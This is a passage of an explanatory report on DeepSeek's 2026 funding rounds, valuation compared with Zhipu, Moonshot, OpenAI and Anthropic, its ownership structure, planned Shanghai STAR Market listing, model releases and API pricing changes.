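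| Developer | Status | Date | Value (US$ billion) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | private | August 2025 | over 330 | price of a buyback of employees' shares |
| Zhipu | listed | 8 June 2026 | 80 | market value |
| Zhipu | listed | 22 June 2026 | 136 | market value |
| DeepSeek | private | June 2026 | 52 | post-money valuation |
| Moonshot | private | May 2026 | over 20 | post-money valuation |
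| Moonshot | private | 8 June 2026 | 30 | pre-money valuation it was seeking |
| MiniMax | listed | 22 June 2026 | 25 | market value |

DeepSeek was easily the most valuable of the private Chinese companies that mainly develop language models. To overtake it, a smaller developer such as StepFun would have needed a valuation two and a half times Moonshot's in May. Even the valuation Moonshot sought in June was far below DeepSeek's.

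ByteDance is private too, and it was worth at least six times as much as DeepSeek. But it earns most of its money from advertising and apps, and few people would call a company founded in 2012 a startup. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models and are much larger than DeepSeek, but they have been on the stock market for years.

DeepSeek could be called China's most valuable AI startup in June only if listed companies don't count as startups. Zhipu, also an independent model developer, had been listed for only five months and was already worth more than DeepSeek when the round became public in mid-June. On 8 June, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put Zhipu's value at $80 billion. It reached HK$933.6 billion ($119 billion) on 18 June after rising 26% in a day, according to *港股收跌，互联网巨头普跌；智谱大涨26%创新高，市值达9336亿港元* (杜, 2026). Four days later it passed HK$1 trillion.

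Zhipu's market value was an unreliable measure, though. Its shares fell as low as HK$1,274 on 5 June, more than 36% below a record set a week earlier, according to 金融界's *纳入恒生科指之前最后一个交易日，港股大模型双雄智谱、MiniMax遭遇重挫* (2026). On 22 June they closed at HK$2,410. 虎嗅网 attributed much of the rise to Anthropic's decision on 13 June to stop offering its flagship models outside the United States, just as Zhipu released a strong new model.

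A shortage of shares made these swings larger. Less than a tenth of Zhipu's shares were available to trade, because its early investors could not yet sell. An economist quoted by National Business Daily said buyers were crowding into the few AI shares on offer, partly because they expected new demand from the mainland after Zhipu joined a major index. Zhipu's business alone hardly justified the price. In 2025 its revenue was 724 million yuan, about 15 times DeepSeek's, and its loss was 4.7 billion yuan, about five times DeepSeek's.

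DeepSeek's valuation has a similar weakness. Outsiders bought 8.8% of the company, and the $52 billion valuation applies the price they paid per share to the other 91.2%. Nobody has tried to sell that much of DeepSeek, and a large sale would probably lower the price. Zhipu's shareholders could at least find a buyer on any trading day, while DeepSeek's shareholders reportedly had to wait up to five years to sell.

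### How the ranking changed by late 2026

Moonshot nearly caught up over the summer. In July it released K3, a model that approached the performance of the best American ones, and closed a $3.5 billion round at a $35 billion valuation, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot had originally hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion.

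By early August, Moonshot had opened another round at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). If Moonshot raised even $2 billion on those terms, its post-money valuation would pass DeepSeek's $51.8 billion. DeepSeek's title therefore rested for a few months on a price agreed in May, although the company was already asking new investors for a much higher one.

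The second round again put DeepSeek's valuation clearly above the one Moonshot was seeking. It valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

DeepSeek may have overtaken Zhipu as well. On 30 October, TMTPost reported that Zhipu and MiniMax had lost much of their market value since the summer, when their early investors became free to sell. A fall of about a third since 22 June would have put Zhipu below DeepSeek's new valuation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent remain far larger.

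### OpenAI's and Anthropic's fundraising

Semafor noted that DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round was a record for a Chinese AI developer, but that OpenAI had recently raised $122 billion and Anthropic $65 billion. Anthropic's round was larger than DeepSeek's $50 billion valuation.

The American companies also had far more revenue. According to The Standard, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $11.5 billion in the second. Relative to its sales, DeepSeek's round was the largest of the three.

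| Company | Amount raised (US$ billion) | Annualized revenue (US$ billion) | Years of revenue raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 122 | 22.8 (first quarter) | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 65 | 46 (second quarter) | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 7.4 | about 0.45 (July) | 16 |

DeepSeek was asking investors to pay for a business that mostly did not exist yet. Anthropic's investors were also relying on growth, but Anthropic already had billions of dollars in monthly sales.

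The gap in computing power is even wider than the gap in funding. By October, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China, more than five times its price in most countries, according to TMTPost. At that price, all 51 billion yuan would buy about 21,500 chips. The same chips would cost less than $1.5 billion elsewhere, so OpenAI's round could buy more than 80 times as many.

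An analyst quoted by Semafor thought that limited access to American chips made it pointless for DeepSeek to match its rivals' budgets. The chip limits and DeepSeek's exclusion of foreign investors may explain why it raised less. But the chip limits are hardly a reason to pay a higher multiple for its shares, since a company that gets a fifth as much computing for its money has to use it much better to keep up.

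### The case that investors paid too much

DeepSeek looks very expensive by American standards. With $450 million of annualized revenue, it would be worth about $15 billion at OpenAI's revenue multiple and $10 billion at Anthropic's. DeepSeek was asking for a $10 billion valuation in April, before investors started competing for its shares.

DeepSeek's valuation then rose fivefold in seven weeks, between mid-April and early June. It is hard to believe that the company itself became five times as valuable in that time, even with the release of V4 and growing sales. The original headline of the South China Morning Post article *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) included the phrase "AI investor mania". Investors may also have been reassured by Zhipu's market value, which depended on a small number of tradable shares.

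DeepSeek's open weights are a further reason for caution, because other companies can host its models, which limits what DeepSeek can charge. Moonshot also publishes its weights and has the same problem. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open-weight AI was still losing money. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, which should make their revenue easier to defend.

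Three companies close to the deal, Korrun, By-Health and Andon Health, warned their shareholders that DeepSeek was an early-stage company in a highly valued industry, the Shanghai Securities News reported. Such warnings are routine, so they are weak evidence of caution. Bloomberg's billionaires index put Liang's entire fortune at $36 billion on 15 July, according to 凤凰网科技, but his stake of about 77% in DeepSeek would have been worth $40 billion at the round's price. Bloomberg may have discounted the valuation because nobody could trade the shares, or it may have assumed that Liang owned less.

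### The case that the price was low

The best argument for a higher price is that DeepSeek turned willing buyers away. A seller in that position can normally charge more.

The lack of votes and the reported lock-up also made the shares less valuable to their buyers, so these professional investors would presumably have paid more for unrestricted shares.

The second round seems to support this view. Within months, investors paid more per share, again without getting votes. The increase was about 45% based on the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or 42% based on the sums they reportedly paid. That proves there was demand at a higher price, but not that DeepSeek was worth it. The later buyers included Tencent and CATL's affiliates, who already knew the company, but they were buying in the same excited market.

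Revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualized revenue doubled from $500 million in August to $1 billion in September, which cut the ratio of its first-round valuation to revenue to 52. That is not so far from OpenAI's ratio of 34 in June, especially given how quickly DeepSeek is growing.

Some of that growth came from higher prices, which Bloomberg reported in August that DeepSeek had raised "by multiple times". If the average customer's price at least doubled, usage must have stayed flat or fallen, since revenue only doubled. The September figure is consistent with what Liang told investors in May, that DeepSeek could double its prices and lose hardly any usage. But a company can increase revenue this way only a few times, and low prices were much of the reason customers had chosen DeepSeek.

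### How much DeepSeek has to grow

For the investors, the price was reasonable if DeepSeek can grow into it before they are able to sell. If they want to earn 20% a year, each share has to be worth 2.49 times its purchase price by mid-2031. At the first-round price, one yuan of registered capital cost 21,333 yuan (320 billion divided by 15 million), and the second round has since increased the registered capital to about 19.92 million yuan. The whole company would therefore need to be worth:

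21,333 yuan × 2.49 × 19.92 million ≈ 1.06 trillion yuan

That is about $156 billion, slightly more than Zhipu's market value on 22 June. If the stock market then valued DeepSeek at 22 times revenue, as investors valued Anthropic in June, it would need about $7 billion in yearly revenue. Starting from $1 billion in September 2026, its revenue would have to grow about 50% a year. At 10 times revenue, which is still generous for a mature company, it would need almost $16 billion and growth of nearly 80% a year. Any further sale of shares at a low price would raise these targets.

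Growth of 50% a year is plausible for a company whose annualized revenue rose from $12 million to $1 billion in nine months. The 80% is much harder, because by then DeepSeek would have to win a large share of business customers while other hosts offered DeepSeek's models at competing prices. Based on what investors could see in May, they overpaid by any ordinary standard, but by September the price looked fairly sensible for a risky investment. Much of the difference came from a few months of API sales, a short record for a stake they may have to hold until 2031.

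## The second round and the plan to list in Shanghai, July to December 2026

DeepSeek went back to investors in July 2026, the same month the registry first showed its outside shareholders. It sought 50 billion yuan and had raised about 105.5 billion ($15.7 billion) by late October. It was also preparing to list in 2027 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. DeepSeek has published no terms for this round either, so the evidence again comes from the registry and unnamed sources.

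### From 50 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

Several dealmakers told the magazine Caijing that DeepSeek wanted to raise 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and hoped to sign by late August, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). They said DeepSeek had "restarted" the round, presumably after the pause in late July. Signing took until about the start of October. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, nearly double its first target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). TMTPost reported that the registry entry is dated 17 November.

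The Information, as relayed by 智东西, gave two reasons why DeepSeek doubled the target partway through the round. Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive in China, where the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of the round. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended.

The chip prices explain only a small part of the increase. To buy the same number of servers, DeepSeek would have needed:

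50 billion yuan × (19 ÷ 15) ≈ 63 billion yuan

Strong demand for the shares and the wish for a reserve better explain the other 42 billion yuan. Yicai reported that DeepSeek raised the target twice because so many investors wanted to take part. In the spring, DeepSeek had responded to similar demand by raising its price fivefold. This time it apparently kept the price it had set in July and sold more shares. The existing owners gave up about 17% of the company to raise 105.5 billion yuan, instead of about 9% to raise 50 billion. Selling the extra shares makes sense if Liang thought the price might fall.

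At October's prices, 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 B300 chips. In May, Liang had told investors that training a model as large as the biggest American one would take 50,000 chips of the same generation. The second round alone could not pay for that many, but the two rounds together could if DeepSeek spent the money on little else and could find a supplier.

### What the first investors gained on paper

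The press put DeepSeek's post-money valuation at 615.5 billion yuan. Subtracting the new money gives a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, 45% more than the 351 billion at which the first round closed.

The registry suggests a slightly smaller gain. DeepSeek had 16,447,496 yuan of registered capital and added 3,471,211, according to 凤凰网科技. If all the new investors paid the same price, the pre-money valuation was:

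105.5 billion × (16,447,496 ÷ 3,471,211) = 499.9 billion yuan

This is the 500 billion yuan DeepSeek was asking for in July. The post-money valuation would then be 605.5 billion, and nobody has explained the extra 10 billion in the press figure. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, the first investors' shares had gained about 42%. The commercial investors' 29.9 billion yuan was worth 42.6 billion, and the 40 million from the luggage maker Anhui Korrun was worth 57 million.

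They can't sell their shares yet, so their gain is based on the price other investors paid. About 64 billion yuan of the new money came from investors who had held no DeepSeek shares before, which makes the price more credible than if existing shareholders had set it among themselves.

Liang may have gained far more. If he paid his 20 billion yuan for the shares DeepSeek issued to him in April, those shares were worth about 152 billion yuan at the second round's price.

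### The new investors in Hangzhou Chengyan

The legal structure hardly changed. The 31 new investors joined Hangzhou Chengyan, a holding platform formed in August, which Liang controls through Hangzhou Chengce. As in the first round, the investors have no votes, 郑 reported.

The registry lists each investor's share of the platform. The contributions below are those shares multiplied by the 104.5 billion yuan the platform took in. Almost all the contributions are round numbers, which is good evidence that the total is right.

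| Investor | Business | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Contribution (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Internet | 9.57% | 10 |
| CATL's affiliated funds | Batteries | 9.57% | 10 |
| China Mobile | Telecom operator | 7.65% | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | Stockbroker | 7.65% | 8 |
| Monolith | Venture capital | 7.17% | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life | Insurance | 4.78% | 5 |
| China Telecom | Telecom operator | 2.87% | 3 |
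| Vivo | Phones | 2.87% | 3 |
| Midea | Home appliances | 2.87% | 3 |
| Meituan's investment arm | Food delivery | 2.87% | 3 |
| Luxshare | Electronics manufacturing | 2.77% | 2.9 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | Chipmaking | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| GigaDevice | Memory chips | 1.43% | 1.5 |
| 16 others | Mostly investment firms | 36.3% | 38 |

The Information also named the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors. The platform's partners include GigaDevice, which Zhu founded, and Shixi Capital (石溪资本), an investment firm linked to GigaDevice. CXMT is not a partner, but it may have invested through one of the funds. Of the first round's investors, only JD.com is missing.

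The registry is consistent with the reported 27% share of state money. China Mobile, CITIC Securities, the China Life fund, China Telecom and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC supplied 26 billion yuan. Adding the SMIC fund's investment and the national AI fund's probable second purchase brings the total to about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round.

The press compared this with 2% in the first round, which exaggerates the change because the 2% is a share of the full 51 billion yuan, including Liang's own money. The state supplied about 3% of what outsiders invested in June. Neither percentage counts public money inside private funds such as Monolith's. State-linked investors still became much more important, although several are commercial businesses that could want DeepSeek's shares or models for ordinary business reasons.

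DeepSeek remained selective about its investors. It wanted industrial investors that could work with it, and it made some of them invest through a fund instead of joining the platform, according to the STAR Market Daily. It also rejected one backer that several investment firms were competing to sign up. Investors from the first round got priority, and everyone received little information about the company. Some potential investors worked out their likely return after taxes and fees and decided to wait.

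Thirteen listed companies invested indirectly in DeepSeek through Monolith's fund, including the bubble-tea chain Mixue, Zijin Mining and the video site Bilibili.

In September, reports named a state investment platform from the city of Hefei among the new investors, but it isn't on the November list. It may be the unnamed state investor whose rules kept it out of Liang's structure, or it may have joined through a fund.

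### Why Liang still owns about two-thirds

凤凰网科技 puts Liang's remaining ownership at about 67.42% but does not show the calculation. The figure is the sum of his direct stake, now 25.60%, and his part of the 49.70% that belongs to the older partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en. It comes out right if he owns about 84.1% of that partnership:

25.60% + (84.1% × 49.70%) = 67.4%

This conflicts with Liu's report that Liang's effective ownership was 84.3% after the April share issue. If that figure is right, he owned only about 76% of Ningbo Cheng'en, and his total would now be 63.5%.

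Most likely, the 84.3% describes his position before April, when he held 1% of DeepSeek directly and the partnership held 99%:

1% + (84.1% × 99%) = 84.3%

The higher figure is therefore probably correct. It would also mean that Liang owned almost 82% of DeepSeek after the first round, not 77%. The second round reduced his ownership by about 14 percentage points, but he still controls 99.6% of the votes.

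### Preparing for the STAR Market

Liang had once said that he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not his goal, Yicai recalled in November. But in mid-July, TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) reported that preparations had begun. DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks and aimed to finish its financial reports by the end of December, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. It would then file in late 2026 or early 2027 and list during 2027. Gordon gave the second quarter as the earliest date.

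Moonshot is planning to list in Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax already trade. Gordon explains that companies China regards as national champions usually list on the mainland first. Hong Kong has more foreign investors, but Chinese regulators treat a listing there as an overseas one and are less certain to approve it for a company with strategic technology. DeepSeek had already turned away foreign money, so it had less to gain from Hong Kong than its rivals did.

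On 9 September, a source confirmed to the 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. 金融界 reported that CITIC was examining the company but that the two had not signed a formal tutoring agreement. Before a company applies to list, the broker tutors its managers in the duties of a listed company. This tutoring must normally last at least three months, so DeepSeek would have had to start by the end of September to file in 2026.

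DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao (严文韬), in late September. He is a former partner at the venture arm of Hillhouse, an investment firm that had expected to join the first round but did not.

On 19 November, Yicai was still reporting that DeepSeek planned to file at the end of the year, but early 2027 looks more realistic. DeepSeek's registered name that month still showed it as a limited liability company, and it must become a joint-stock company before it applies. Waiting would also let it use its 2026 accounts. One of the STAR Market's standards for companies without profits requires 300 million yuan of revenue in the latest year, and DeepSeek fell far short of that in 2025 but had passed it by July 2026. Its low 2025 revenue doesn't prevent it from filing sooner, because the exchange has another route for technology companies with little revenue.

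CITIC Securities has a conflict of interest. It paid 8 billion yuan for an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek, so it would profit from a high share price while being responsible for checking what DeepSeek tells the public. The prospectus should disclose this.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

In September, an unnamed market insider predicted that DeepSeek would be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, according to 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026). That is three to five times the valuation investors had just agreed to. It looked less likely by November, as shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had fallen sharply since the summer. On 18 November, National Business Daily's site carried headlines about a sixth straight daily loss for Hong Kong's technology index and a fifth for America's S&P 500.

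The fall didn't stop the second round, which entered the registry the day before those headlines. The investors kept to the term sheets they had signed by early October, which used a price set in July. They might not have accepted the same price in November.

A longer slump would probably reduce the listing price or delay the listing. DeepSeek has the money to wait, because it raised far more than the 11 billion yuan it spent on infrastructure in the first seven months of the year. In that respect, doubling the round already looks sensible. A delay would hurt the investors more, because an early listing is their best chance of a shorter lock-up.

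### How a 2027 listing fits a five-year lock-up

The lock-up reported in June would keep first-round investors from selling until mid-2031, but it reportedly ends early if DeepSeek lists. Even then, investors could not sell on the first day of trading, because the exchange has its own lock-up rules.

The three-year rule for recent buyers would probably apply to both rounds. 腾讯科技 reported in September that DeepSeek might shorten the second round's private lock-up from five years to three to suit the listing rules.

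The holding platforms could face a stricter rule, because Liang's company runs both and the exchange might count their shares as under his control. A controlling shareholder on the STAR Market cannot sell for three years after the listing. If DeepSeek is still losing money when it lists, the ban lasts three full financial years and only small sales are allowed in the two years after that, unless the company becomes profitable sooner.

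| Rule that applies | Earliest sale if DeepSeek lists in mid-2027 |
|---|---|
| Three years from purchase, first round | July 2029 |
| Three years from purchase, second round | November 2029 |
| Three years from listing, if the platforms count as Liang's | mid-2030 |
| The same, if DeepSeek stays unprofitable | 2031, in small amounts |
| Private five-year lock-up, if DeepSeek never lists | mid-2031 |

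A listing could therefore let the first investors exit almost two years earlier or only a few months earlier, depending largely on whether the exchange considers who owns the platforms' money or who controls their votes. Liang has good reason to want it to consider ownership, since his control would otherwise make his investors wait longer.

### What the money has bought so far

DeepSeek wanted the money from the second round for computing, model development, and hiring and keeping staff, according to 智通财经. In *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, Li (2026) also gave rising computing costs as the reason for the round. Nobody has published what DeepSeek has spent since July.

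DeepSeek has hired more slowly than it planned. In late June it set out to at least double every department, but it still had about 300 employees in early September. On 7 September it advertised 150 more jobs in the team that builds its "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks as an agent. Filling them all would increase the company's staff by about half.

Yicai reported in a headline on 7 November that DeepSeek's service had crashed again and that the company put its average success rate at 91%. Several months after the first round, DeepSeek evidently still had either too few chips or trouble running those it had.

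智通财经 also reported that DeepSeek had invested about 316 million yuan, through its funds, in the stock market listings of CXMT and the robot maker Unitree. High-Flyer's funds could have bought these shares with their clients' money, since investment funds often buy into new listings. Even if the money was DeepSeek's, it was about 0.2% of what the two rounds raised.

The models are easier to follow, because DeepSeek (2026) lists its releases by date. The July release comes from DeepSeek's *Change Log*.

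| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Official version of V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model |
| 13 August | Official version of V4 Pro |
| 21 August | Experimental V4 Flash that handles images |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash |
| 17 October | Updated V4.1 Flash |
| 13 November | API tools for building chatbots |

The July model kept the size and design of the April preview, and DeepSeek repeated only the last stage of its training. V4.1 Flash, by contrast, has a new design with 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4 Pro. It uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) reported that the model beat V4 Pro on benchmarks and needed a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to keep track of a long text.

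Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that V4.1 Flash also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks. Early outside tests suggested good performance for the price more than a clear lead. Liang had told investors in May that matching a rival model, probably Opus, was a fairly certain target. DeepSeek seems to have come close to that target within four months. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that the October update completed tasks faster and gave shorter answers.

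The new money probably had little to do with these models. V4.1 Flash came out only two months after the first investors appeared in the registry, and most of the work on its design must have started earlier. Liang wanted the money for the much larger model he had described in May, which DeepSeek did not expect to start training before the end of 2026. V4.1 Pro, the larger version of the current model, was still not on DeepSeek's release list in mid-November.

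### Prices after the May meeting

In May, Liang presented low prices as a form of restraint, and around the same time DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its flagship model permanent. On 13 August it announced higher API prices alongside the official V4 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Some V4 prices rose more than tenfold as demand strained capacity, according to a Computerworld headline on NewsNow's *DeepSeek News*.

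TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also charged more for its API during Beijing's office hours (9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00) from 17 August. Those hours fall in the evening and at night in New York, so American businesses can do a normal day's work at the cheaper rate, which Chinese businesses mostly can't.

DeepSeek cut prices again with V4.1 Flash in September. Whether this saved customers money depended on which model they had used before. The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens, without the discount for text the model has recently processed. The last column gives the cost of a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

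| Model and period | Reading | Writing | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, before the August increase | 0.14 | 0.28 | $0.20 |
| V4 Pro, before the August increase | 0.435 | 0.87 | $0.61 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak, from 10 September | 0.15 | 0.60 | $0.27 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak, from 10 September | 0.30 | 1.20 | $0.54 |

The old prices come from the tracking site ChangeRadar, which still listed them in late August and had probably missed the increase. MATR's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek releases new coding model* (2026) gave the same price of 28 cents for V4 Flash at the start of August.

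Former V4 Pro customers now pay less at any hour for a model that DeepSeek considers better. Former V4 Flash customers also get a better model, but they pay over a third more off-peak and almost three times as much at peak times, and they can no longer buy the old model from DeepSeek.

The ten-month rule Liang described in May explains some of this. Under that rule, a 27% rise in server prices justifies a 27% rise in API prices, and a more efficient model justifies a cut. The rule doesn't justify a tenfold increase unless DeepSeek had been charging far too little for those items. In August, DeepSeek was apparently using prices to hold down demand it could not serve. Liang had never promised investors he wouldn't do this, but customers who had relied on a permanent discount had some reason to complain.

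### Open weights and a growing product line

DeepSeek has kept its word on open weights where the record is clear. It published V4.1 Flash, its best model at the time, with a technical report and under the MIT license, which allows commercial use. It was about to replace V4 Pro with this model. It also offered to help organizations with about 2,000 GPUs run the model themselves, as Liang had said it would. V4.1 Pro will be a harder test, because DeepSeek could earn more from a stronger model if nobody else could host it.

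DeepSeek has kept less closely to Liang's plan to put research before products. He told investors that a few people could maintain the API and that product plans had been a waste of time. By November, DeepSeek was selling a set of tools for building chatbots, including web search, file reading, speech recognition and speech generation. A source told the STAR Market Daily that some of the internet companies in the second round would later do business with DeepSeek. V4.1 Flash launched with two official partners, including Tencent's WorkBuddy.

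The harness team is easier to justify as research, since Liang had called agents the main step toward AGI for 2026. Image handling is also part of the general model, as he said it would be. But speech tools and file readers mainly make the API easier to sell, and a company that plans to show its accounts to stock market investors has an obvious reason to offer them.
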